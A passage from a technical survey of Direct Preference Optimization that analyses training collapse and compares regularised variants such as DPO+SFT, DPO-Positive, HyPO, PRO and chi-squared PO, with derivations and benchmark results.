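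Their theoretical argument has a gap at the same point as DPO's original derivation. They show that the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most the gain in reward divided by β, so only a run that overshoots this optimum can move far from the reference. But the bound does not cover pairs with a single label, on which DPO's loss has no finite optimum.

In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the training data. For Qwen3-8B, 87% of the rejected answers were correct, and DPO cut accuracy from 84% to 49%. For Gemma4-E2B, 27% were correct, and accuracy fell by only one point. The two models differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that part of the decline came from labels that penalised correct answers, rather than from over-optimisation.

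### Conditions that recur before a collapse

Experimenters have varied β more deliberately than any other condition. Rafailov and colleagues changed it while keeping the model, the data and the number of steps fixed, and smaller values led to larger KL divergences and, beyond a point, worse summaries. But the logistic loss did best at the smallest β that Agarwal and colleagues tried, so the largest β isn't always best.

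Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme case in *Less is More*, a study of how to select preference pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO at β = 0.01, for two passes over 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large reward differences. The models still answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600.

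These figures imply an average gap of 3,000, or a margin of 30. A pair with that margin has a weight of about 10^−13 in DPO's gradient, so its own loss stopped widening its gap long before the margin reached 30. Updates on other pairs must account for most of the widening. This is hard to reconcile with theories that treat each pair in isolation, because in those theories the gap grows only logarithmically once the margin is large.

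Researchers have also deliberately varied the amount of training. Deng and colleagues could avoid the breakdown by lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10^−7 to 3 × 10^−7, or by stopping after the first pass through the data. Yamamoto and Kawahara's comparison of three learning rates is consistent with this.

However, training longer on more data is not always harmful. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for two passes over either 2,000 randomly chosen pairs or a full dataset. On TL;DR, the full set did worse, with a win rate of 36.8% against 46.5% for the random subset, even with β at 0.5. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with β at 0.1, the full set did better, with 92.0% against 84.3%. Llama-3-8B also gained from the full UltraFeedback dataset, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 17.3%, compared with 12.3% for a random tenth and 9.6% before preference training.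 These comparisons show only the end of each run, so a model may have been better at some earlier point. But they include clear cases in which two full passes of DPO left a model much better than it started.

Differences in learning rate may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Shi and colleagues used peak rates 10 to 20 times those of Deng and colleagues, and saw a decline within one pass over UltraFeedback.

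The evidence on off-policy pairs, whose responses come from people or other models, is mostly observational. The TL;DR and UltraFeedback collapses all involved such pairs. When Deng and colleagues instead trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, β = 0.01 worked well, and 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as the full 60,000. In a separate experiment, they collected new responses from the latest policy before each of three rounds of DPO, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 42.5% and then 44.5%.

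On-policy responses don't always prevent collapse, though. Yamamoto and Kawahara's rejected answers all came from the model before preference training, and Razin and colleagues' models lost their refusals while training on their own responses. One comparison deliberately varied the source of the responses. With β at 0.1 and two passes over the full data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.6% on the original UltraFeedback responses and 32.3% on its own. Both runs ended well above the starting point of 22.9%, so we can't tell from this comparison whether off-policy pairs cause a collapse. At β = 0.01, the off-policy runs did break down, but Deng and colleagues had also selected the two sets of pairs by different methods, so the source of the responses may not be the cause.

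## Regularising terms added to the loss

A lower learning rate, an earlier stop or a larger β can keep a DPO run from degenerating, but none of them gives the loss a minimiser on a pair with a single label or determines how likely either response should be. An extra term in the loss can do both, though several popular terms do only one.

The table covers the simplest case, with one prompt, one labelled pair, and a policy that can set every probability freely. The weight of the added term is λ.

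| Method | Change to DPO's loss | Finite best gap? | Absolute probabilities determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the preferred response | adds −λ log π(y_w) | no | yes, the preferred response's goes to 1 |
| Likelihood of the reference policy's responses | adds λ KL(π_ref‖π) | yes | yes |
| DPO-Positive | lowers the margin if y_w has lost probability | no | no |
| HyPO | adds λ KL(π‖π_ref) | no, at the usual small β and λ | yes |
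| Reward distillation | squared error against a reward difference | yes | no |
| PRO | adds ties with all other responses | yes | for the pair, but only in total for the rest |

### A likelihood term on good responses

The most common addition is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which falls as the policy gives good responses higher probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the combination, often called DPO+SFT, with three responses whose true rewards are 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a is preferred to b. DPO's loss falls to zero as b's probability does, regardless of how the rest is split between a and c, so a policy that writes a and c half the time each minimises the loss as well as any other. With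 −log π(a) added, the only policy that minimises the loss is the one that always writes a.

That is the right answer only because c is a bad response. If c's reward were 2, the label would be the same and the added term would still drive c's probability to zero. The gap also has no finite best value, because both parts of the loss keep falling as b's probability approaches zero.

If the term instead rewards the likelihood of responses sampled from the reference policy, it equals λ KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant. This becomes infinite if the probability of any of those responses falls to zero, so a minimiser must exist. In the example, with β = 1 and λ = 1, the minimiser gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Response c and every other response outside the comparisons keep exactly their reference probabilities, so all the probability that a gains comes from b.

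For whole texts this protection is weak, because the KL divergence weights each response by its reference probability. If each response in the pair has a reference probability of 10^−50, and β and λ are both 0.1, the best margin is about 115. This means a gap of about 1,150, which is finite but too large to be useful.

Applied to the labelled responses themselves, the term carries far more weight. Fisch and colleagues analyse a version that rewards the likelihood of both responses in each pair. With the preferred response's probability held fixed, the best margin is log(α − 1), where α is the weight of DPO's loss relative to β times the likelihood term. At α = 10 this is log 9, the same as for labels that split 9 to 1. (Between α = 1 and α = 2 the best margin is negative, so the term would reverse the preference.)

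As Liu and colleagues point out, β changes only the size of each pair's gradient, whereas a likelihood term also changes its direction. With the term on preferred responses, the upward push on y_w is

1 + λ/(βσ(−m))

times the downward push on y_l. Take the earlier example of entangled gradients, with lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, where this ratio had to be at least 1.2 to stop the preferred response from losing probability. At β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 is just enough at the start of training. By a margin of 5, DPO's own push has faded so much that the ratio is about 16, and at that ratio the gap shrinks. So in a network with shared weights the term can limit the gap, although it can't do so when every probability is free.

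Liu and colleagues tested the method in the training set-ups of two released chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. They report that it did better than DPO on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and that it lowered the probability of preferred responses much less. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, however, adding a likelihood term helped less than removing pairs of similar responses.

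### The guarantee and its counterexample

The theoretical case for the term starts from a cautious way to choose a policy. For each policy, find the reward function that makes it look worst while still fitting the labels, then choose the policy that does best against its own worst case:

max_π min_r { α(E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) },

where L(r) is the logistic loss of r on the labels. Liu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most roughly C²√(N_R/N). Here C measures how well the data cover that other policy, N_R is the complexity of the class of reward functions and N is the number of pairs. The data therefore have to cover only the policy one hopes to match, not every policy in the class. Poor coverage is still expensive, since doubling C takes 16 times as many pairs to offset.

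This rule is hard to apply to a language model, but swapping the maximum and the minimum simplifies it. For a fixed reward function r, the best policy is π_r, the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β), and the expression that α multiplies then equals β KL(π_ref‖π_r). Writing r in terms of its policy, as DPO does, leaves DPO's loss plus αβ KL(π_ref‖π), which is the likelihood term on the reference policy's responses. (With a different baseline in place of π_ref in the second expectation, the term rewards the likelihood of that baseline's responses, such as the preferred ones.)

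The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't generally form a convex class. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO+SFT can lose the guarantee without convexity.

The main part of their counterexample is a prompt with four responses. The reference policy writes a safe response, a₀, half the time. It writes a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of pairs in the dataset, and a₃ the rest of the time. The class has two reward functions, and both give a₀ a reward of ½ and a₃ a reward of 0. The true one gives a₁ a reward of 1 and a₂ a reward of 0, and the other swaps these two rewards.

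At least 6% of the time, the dataset contains neither a₁ nor a₂. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and their policies have the same likelihood term, so DPO+SFT cannot distinguish between them. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, each policy writes the rare response that its reward function scores higher about 96% of the time. If DPO+SFT selects the wrong policy, its average reward on this prompt is about 0.02, while always writing a₀ earns 0.5. The guarantee ought to cover this safe policy, because it makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference policy does.

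If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, DPO+SFT would choose it. Both a₁ and a₂ would have a reward of ½, no more than a₀'s, and the policy would output a₀ 99.8% of the time. The cautious rule produces the same policy even without the average in the class, so the swap alone causes the damage.

A larger β limits how much probability the policy shifts to a rare response. But Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which a large β stops the policy from moving far enough towards the best response. The shortfall there is at least about 1/log n, which shrinks very slowly as the dataset size n grows. Their own method, χPO, has a shortfall of order 1/√n on the same example.

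The counterexample refutes the general guarantee, but it says little about how often the failure occurs in language models. It works because the class has two members and nothing between them, whereas a large network can represent many intermediate rewards even if its class isn't exactly convex. It also doesn't show that the likelihood term makes DPO worse. (Huang and colleagues mention an online method that subtracts this term instead of adding it, and has a guarantee without convexity. Trying uncertain responses is useful when one can collect labels on them.)

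### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues put their penalty inside the logistic loss. DPO-Positive replaces the margin βh with

β(h − λ max(0, log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)])),

so the penalty applies only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference policy.

With λ = 50, for example, once the preferred response drops below its reference level, a further fall of 1 in its log-probability reduces the margin as much as a fall of 51 in the rejected response's log-probability would increase it. The gradient therefore pushes the preferred response up 51 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. In the example with entangled gradients, both responses would then gain probability until the preferred one returned to its reference level and the penalty switched off. Training would therefore tend to hold the preferred response near or above its starting probability.

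DPO-Positive changes the path that training takes, but it does not rule out the bad policies at the end of that path. For a pair labelled once, there is still no finite gap that minimises the loss, because the loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does. This happens even if the preferred response stays at a millionth of its reference probability, since the penalty is then fixed and a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability outweighs it.

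Pal and colleagues used the method to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average over 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. This is evidence that the loss works at scale, but the score also depends on the starting model and the data.

### A KL penalty on fresh samples

HyPO, which Song and colleagues derive from their coverage theorems, adds λ KL(π‖π_ref) to DPO's loss. At every training step, HyPO samples two new responses per prompt from the current policy and estimates the gradient of the penalty from their log likelihood ratios. It needs neither labels for these samples nor a reward model.

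Reverse KL strongly discourages the policy from writing things that the reference policy almost never writes, but it does little to stop a response's probability from falling to zero. As Guo and colleagues note, a response contributes π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which goes to zero as π(y) does. Let p be the probability of the rejected response in a pair labelled once. As p approaches zero, DPO's loss shrinks like p^β, while the reduction in the penalty from keeping the response shrinks like p log(1/p). For β below 1, the reduction in the penalty is much smaller than DPO's loss, so removing the response completely lowers the total loss. With a small λ, the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability and keeps all the others in the reference policy's proportions. This minimiser has an infinite gap but is harmless, unlike most of DPO's minimisers.

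Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation data for one epoch, with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 posts.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

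The averages are over three random seeds, and the differences in win rate are larger than the standard deviations, which are at most 2.5 points. HyPO took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO. Its win rate was still lower than that of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in earlier work.

Some of the gain may come from staying closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' curves for this task suggest that a DPO run stopped at a KL divergence of 49 might also have beaten one that reached 69. A comparison at equal KL would show whether fresh samples help more than a larger β or earlier stopping.

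Song and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs with each method, and HyPO kept the policy closer to the reference. They plotted only the KL divergence for this test, so we can't tell whether the summaries stayed good. They may not have, since Agarwal and colleagues' DPO model collapsed despite a KL penalty whose coefficient was nominally 50 times HyPO's.

In a test on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. But HyPO's penalty in this test also included response length, so its advantage over DPO may not be due entirely to the KL term.

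### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues change the target of the loss. They train an ordinary reward model on the labels and then fit the policy to its scores with the loss

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh)²,

where h is the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂. The best gap is the reward difference divided by β. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 2 gives a target of 20, and a near-tie with a difference of 0.1 gives a target of 1.

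The method works like IPO with a separate target for each pair. These targets never conflict, because they are all differences between scores from the same reward model. IPO uses the same target for every pair, and those targets can conflict, as in the earlier three-action example. Fisch and colleagues point out that even adding a label that agrees with the others can then reduce the preferred action's lead. With a target of 5, the labels A over B and B over C put A ahead of C by 10, but adding the label A over C cuts that lead to 6.7.

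As in ordinary RLHF, the targets are finite because of how the developer trains the reward model, not because of the labels. Fisch and colleagues trained theirs for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, a little over six passes through 30,000 pairs. With distillation, the developer therefore decides when to stop training the reward model rather than the policy. Once the rewards are fixed, training the policy for longer does not raise its targets.

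Distillation constrains absolute probabilities no more than IPO does, unless the pairs cover every possible response. The paper's proof of equivalence with RLHF assumes this coverage. In practice, distillation could constrain them more, because the reward model can score unlabelled pairs, including responses that the policy has only recently begun to produce. In the experiments, however, the policy trained on the same pairs as the reward model.

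A single reward model may be wrong, so the pessimistic version uses several, r₁ to r_k, and minimises

min_i L_distill(r_i, π) + γ KL(π_ref‖π).

The policy can match any one of the reward models in the set, and the KL term favours those whose optimal policy is close to the reference. Fisch and colleagues derive this objective from the goal of doing well under the worst reward in the set, but their derivation swaps the maximum and minimum, as the one for DPO+SFT does. In the four-response counterexample, each of the two candidate policies does worse than the reference policy under the other reward function.

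Their main experiment simulates a dataset in which summary length is misleadingly correlated with preference. They relabelled the TL;DR pairs with an "oracle" reward model, which preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. From these they built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. All the policies started from PaLM-2-XS, and the oracle scored their summaries.

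When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the version with several reward models generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with the KL term but no distillation did not outperform the distillation methods, so the reward targets seem to matter more than the regulariser.

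The ensemble's success depended on knowing how the data was biased. Fisch and colleagues trained its five reward models on subsets they had built with different length biases, and the policy tended to match a reward model whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's training set. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run brought no gain.

On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, which Fisch and colleagues had not biased, the differences were small. The ensemble version beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% to 46.9%, and distillation from a single model tied at 48.2% each. For the biased-data experiment, Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep. This is sensible practice, but it hides any collapse late in training, so the results are better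 evidence about misleading labels than about whether training degenerates.

### PRO and the missing ties

Guo and colleagues designed PRO to deal with both problems at once. It starts from an identity for DPO's loss on a pair with margin m:

log(1 + e^(−m)) = −m/2 + ½[log(1 + e^m) + log(1 + e^(−m))].

The DPO loss splits into two parts, called the optimiser and the regulariser. The optimiser, −m/2, changes sign when the label is reversed. The regulariser is the same whichever response won, and it is lowest when the margin m is zero. At large positive margins it grows like m/2 and almost cancels the optimiser, leaving a tiny slope that keeps increasing the margin.

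Averaged over all pairs of responses from a sampling distribution μ, the optimiser becomes

−β E_μ[s(y) log π(y)],

where s(y) is the probability that y beats another sampled response, minus ½. Each response now has a single score, so the method also works with ratings of individual responses. Estimating the scores requires labels, but the regulariser doesn't, so in principle it can run over every possible response.

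DPO in effect estimates both the optimiser term and the regulariser from the labelled pairs alone. The regulariser then depends only on each pair's margin, which leaves the absolute probabilities undetermined. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the truncated regulariser, arguing that the optimiser term depends on each log-probability separately. But the scores average to zero over the labelled responses, so the optimiser term also depends only on the margin. A more accurate explanation is that only the full regulariser can supply the missing information.

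The full regulariser also compares each labelled response with all the unseen ones. Guo and colleagues prove that at any minimiser, every unseen response has the same likelihood ratio, C. Responses with positive scores have ratios above C, and those with negative scores have ratios below it.

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so PRO treats all unseen responses as one "hyper response", H. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which the training code already computes. This grouping doesn't change the optimal probabilities of the labelled responses. In an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and one label for A over B, PRO's minimiser gives A a probability of 0.59, B 0.13 and the unseen C 0.28. Under DPO, C could have any probability below 1.

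The regularised loss has a minimiser if the regulariser's coefficient α is large enough. As the probability of a rejected response approaches zero, the optimiser term falls and the regulariser rises, both without limit and in proportion to −log π(y), so a large enough α ensures that the regulariser outweighs the optimiser term. Guo and colleagues prove that α ≥ 1/η² is sufficient for pairwise labels, where η is the share of the regulariser's sampling weight that falls on the labelled responses. With equal weight on y_w, y_l and H, η is ⅔, so α ≥ 2.25 is sufficient.

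When α is exactly 1/η², PRO is equivalent to DPO on an enlarged dataset in which every labelled response has tied with H. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so the graph in Ford's condition has arrows both ways between H and each labelled response. A path of wins therefore leads from the rejected response through H to the preferred one, so the condition holds and a minimiser exists.

PRO controls unseen responses much less for whole texts than in the three-response example. H contains almost everything the policy might write, so its probability is close to 1 before and after training, and its log likelihood ratio is close to zero. Guo and colleagues set this ratio to zero in all the reported runs. The loss for a pair is then DPO's loss plus, for each of the two responses, a penalty for moving away from its reference probability. This loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.5. At β =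 0.1, that margin makes the preferred response about 1,900 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one about 1,900 times less likely.

PRO does not determine how the policy divides probability within H. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters little, because most unseen responses start out so improbable that even a moderate increase leaves them rare. But a policy that has collapsed into repetitive text also gives H a probability of almost 1. PRO can therefore prevent a collapse only indirectly, by limiting how much the probabilities of the labelled responses change and how much this shifts the probabilities of other responses.

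This indirect effect seems useful in the experiments. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B for one epoch on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, at β = 0.1. DPO's responses grew much longer during training and their win rate fell substantially, whereas PRO's length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, had instructions to favour concise answers, which would have counted against DPO's long ones.

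They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch, with several values of β for each method. The table gives the best results.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 8.7% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 4.3% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| MT-Bench | 4.87 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval | 2.4% | 19.2% | 29.0% |
| ARC | 51.5% | 61.8% | 61.3% |

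PRO has a large advantage on the instruction-following test IFEval, but none on the raw win rate or ARC. During these runs, the likelihood ratio of the preferred responses rose and then fell under DPO, but stayed above 1 under PRO.

The most informative experiment used a version of PRO for single responses labelled good or bad. Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the good responses, and the trained model produced repeated and meaningless tokens, with a win rate of 5.6%. Making β ten or a hundred times larger didn't solve the problem. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% they had reached with all the data. Their explanation is that β controls how quickly the regulariser's pull reaches its maximum, whereas α controls the maximum. This is fairly direct evidence that β can't replace an explicit regulariser.

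### Recipes of released models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an early large-scale use of such a term. Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues trained with DPO at β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10^−5, and added a term for the likelihood of the preferred response with a weight of 0.2. They said the term was meant to preserve the format of the model's answers and keep the log-probability of preferred responses from falling.

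The strength of that term depends on whether it sums or averages over tokens. For a 200-token response at the start of training, summing would make the upward push 5 times the downward push, while averaging would make it only 1.02 times.

The developers also left formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of a turn, out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and the developers had seen models repeat the ends of their answers or stop abruptly. Like most such recipes, this one changed many things together, so the quality of the final model is weak evidence for the value of any single change.

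Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, used DPO with each response's log-ratio divided by its length for the open Tülu 3 models. They trained at β = 5 for one epoch, without a likelihood term. They chose this loss after comparing it with ordinary DPO, SimPO and PPO on an early version of the model, a more thorough test than most recipes get. The large β is misleading, because for two responses of 500 tokens the loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. Deng and colleagues saw models break down at that value after two epochs on their own data, but not after one.

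*Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, keeps the length-normalised loss but changes the pairs, taking preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reports that further supervised training on the preferred responses alone made the Olmo model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. In such a case, a likelihood term on the preferred responses could do harm, because it pulls the policy towards text that is useful mainly in contrast with the rejected responses.

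## Losses that penalise large likelihood ratios

KL regularisation itself allows very large likelihood ratios. Its optimal policy reweights π_ref by e^(r/β), so at β = 0.1 a reward advantage of 2 multiplies the odds between two responses by 485 million. This is possible because the penalty for each response grows only with the logarithm of its ratio, so each tenfold increase in the response's likelihood adds the same 2.3β.

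Huang and colleagues charge for the ratio itself. Their method, χPO, uses the χ² divergence, which depends only on the average likelihood ratio of the policy's own responses,

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The earlier policy makes one response 22,000 times as likely, which raises that response's probability to 10%. The policy's KL divergence is below 1, but its C(π) is about 2,200.

C(π) also measures how far a policy can magnify errors in the reward. Suppose the estimated reward differences have a root mean squared error of ε on responses from π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on π's responses is at most √C(π) times ε, up to a constant. For the policy above, this factor is 47, even though the KL divergence is small.

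### From log z to z + log z

χPO penalises the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. Write z for a response's likelihood ratio. At the optimum, the reward equals βφ(z) plus a constant for the prompt, where

φ(z) = z + log z.

The constant cancels between two responses, as in DPO, and the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(clip[βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l)]).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R. The only other change to DPO is that φ replaces the logarithm.

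For a reward difference of 2 at β = 0.1, the link's values for the two responses must differ by 20. If the rejected response keeps a ratio of 1, the preferred response's ratio must be 485 million with the logarithm. With the new link, it must satisfy z + log z = 21, which gives about 18.

The same calculation bounds every ratio at the optimum. Ratios average to 1 under π_ref, so some response has a ratio of at most 1 and a link value of at most 1. Every other response's link value is at most R/β higher than this response's, so no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. Under KL regularisation, the bound is e^(R/β).

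This limit is tight for whole texts. A ratio of 18, spread evenly over a 50-word response, makes each word only 6% more likely. At β = 0.05 and R = 1, no ratio can exceed 21, so the KL divergence can't exceed log 21, or about 3. HyPO's summarisation models, which improved on DPO's, had KL divergences of 27 and 49.

### A guarantee that needs one well-covered policy

Let π* be any comparison policy. Apart from constants and a factor for the size of the policy class, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's average true reward falls short of π*'s by at most

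V e^(2R) √(C(π*)/n) + βC(π*) + V² e^(4R)/(βn),

where n is the number of pairs and V bounds the implied reward differences. Only the coverage of π* appears, whereas DPO's guarantee needs global coverage.

The proof uses the optimality of χPO's policy for its own implied reward under the combined penalty. The implied reward may overestimate the policy's value by about √C(π̂) times ε, but the penalty subtracts about (β/2)C(π̂). The difference is at most ε²/(2β), however large C(π̂) is. A KL penalty can't offset the error like this because it may stay small while C(π̂) is huge.

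In the four-response counterexample to DPO+SFT, the wrong reward function makes the policy write a rare, worthless response 96% of the time under DPO's link. The probability of the safe response, the best one in the data, falls from 50% to 4%. Huang and colleagues point out that this drop is likelihood displacement, caused here by a restricted class of rewards that extrapolates wrongly to unseen responses. Under χPO's link, the same reward function gives the worthless response a likelihood ratio of about 10 and a probability of 0.5%, and the policy writes the safe response more than 99% of the time.

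The bound V looks circular, since it amounts to assuming that no likelihood ratio exceeds about V/β. The defence is that the target policy already satisfies such a limit, so a developer could discard every policy that violates it and lose nothing. With KL regularisation, the target itself may have ratios near e^(R/β), in which case the same pruning would discard it.

The flatness of the logistic loss also remains. It produces the factor e^(2R), but the exponent now contains the range of the rewards instead of the log-ratio gap. At R = 2 and β = 0.1, e^(2R) is about 55, while e^(R/β) is about 485 million.

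### The rejected response can still vanish

The new link restrains ratios above 1 but does almost nothing to ratios near zero, where z is negligible and φ(z) is close to log z. On a pair labelled once, χPO without the clip therefore has no minimiser, for the same reason that DPO has none. The loss also leaves absolute probabilities unconstrained. For example, if the preferred response has a millionth of its reference probability and the rejected response's ratio is 485 million times smaller, the two still differ by 20 on the link's scale.

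The clip does create minimisers. At R = 1, the loss on the pair reaches its lowest value, 0.13, at a margin of 2 and stays there for larger margins, so every policy with a margin of at least 2 is a minimiser. At β = 0.1, if the preferred response stays at a ratio of 1, the rejected one becomes about 180 million times less likely before the clip takes effect. Like SLiC's hinge, the clip doesn't shrink a gap that has grown too large. It also removes the gradient from any pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of more than 2R.

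χPO's link changes the path of training more usefully. The upward push on the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to 1 + z_w, and the downward push on the rejected one to 1 + z_l. In the earlier example of entangled gradients, the preferred response loses probability whenever the ratio of these pushes is below 1.2. The ratio starts at 1, as in DPO, but rises as the rejected response falls. If the gradients stay fixed, the preferred response loses less than 2% of its probability before it starts to recover. Under DPO it had lost a third by a gap of 5. The protection depends on the preferred response not having fallen far already. Once its likelihood ratio is below 0.2, the balance can't reach 1.2 even if the rejected response has vanished.

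### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 92,900 pairs from TL;DR. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table gives win rates at the end of each run, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
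| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the two-pass runs tracked over time, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving and then levelled off. χPO's policy also had a much lower KL divergence at the same β. At β = 0.05, though, χPO still lost 8 points between two passes and four.

These runs used the link z^a + γ log z, because z + log z had sometimes made training unstable. A small search set a and γ for each setting. In five of the six settings a was ¼, which penalises large ratios much less than z does. If the rejected response's ratio is 1, a difference of 20 between the two responses' link values then allows the preferred response a ratio of about 16,000 at γ = 1, or 150,000 at γ = 0.1. The runs also capped z^a at e^20, but γ log z has no cap, so the cap on z^a alone doesn't give the loss a minimiser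 on a pair labelled once.

DPO had no such search, and the experiment covered only two values of β, both small. A search over two extra settings can hardly explain a 50-point difference at β = 0.005. But the same β has different effects under different links, and a larger β might have kept DPO stable too. The experiment therefore shows that χPO stays stable at a small β, but it doesn't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

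### Other divergences

χPO belongs to a family of losses, one for each way of measuring the distance from the reference policy. An f-divergence is

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(z), with f(1) = 0.

The KL divergence has f(z) = z log z, and the χ² divergence has f(z) = ½(z − 1)². Replacing the KL penalty with D_f puts the derivative f′(z) where DPO has log z. Researchers had derived such losses for convex functions f. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that convexity isn't needed. If f is smooth and f′ has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when

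f′(z) → −∞ as z → 0.

This condition ensures that the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. Without it, many bad responses could have zero probability, and one could no longer tell from their ratios which had the lower reward. The χ² divergence does not meet the condition because its derivative at zero is −1, so χPO needs the KL term.

The condition that makes the derivation possible also means that no unclipped loss in the family has a minimiser on a pair labelled once. If the preferred response's ratio stays fixed and the rejected one's goes to zero, the margin goes to infinity and the loss goes to zero.

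Pipano and colleagues propose a separate condition for resisting likelihood displacement: f should have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. They observe that the same loss also arises from a defective version of RLHF that applies the penalty only to responses in the data, so moving probability to other responses incurs no penalty. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy gives every response in the data a ratio no higher than the one that minimises f, which is 0.37 for DPO and 0.57 for χPO. They prove that the condition is necessary to avoid this drop in likelihood, but not that it is sufficient.

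But the same loss can satisfy or fail the condition, depending on which f is used to write it. Adding k(z − 1) to f, for any constant k, leaves the divergence unchanged because both policies' probabilities sum to one. It adds k to f′, which cancels between the two responses, so the loss is also unchanged. The minimum of f does move, however. For example, the KL divergence can be written with f(z) = z log z − z + 1, whose minimum is at 1, and DPO then satisfies the condition with the same loss as before.

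SquaredPO uses f(z) = ½(log z)², which has its minimum at z = 1, where z is the ratio of a response's likelihood to its likelihood at the start of training. Its link is (log z)/z, so it resembles DPO with a separate coefficient β/z for each response. The link peaks at z = e, so making a preferred response more than about 2.7 times as likely as at the start does not reduce the loss further. As z approaches 0, the link falls very steeply. Suppose β = 0.01 and the preferred response stays at a ratio of 1. SquaredPO reaches a margin of 5 when the rejected response is about 107 times less likely than at the start, while DPO reaches it when the rejected response is 10^217 times less likely.

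Pipano and colleagues attribute the method's stability to the preferred response's coefficient, which grows as that response's probability falls and so strengthens the push to raise it again. This explanation is incomplete, because the rejected response's coefficient grows as well. If the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses fall from 1 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.01, the difference between the link values rises from 23 to 437, so the loss improves even though both responses lose probability. The method is probably stable because each pair reaches a large margin after a small movement. If the preferred response stays near its starting probability, the push on the pair is almost zero by the time the rejected response has become a few hundred times less likely.

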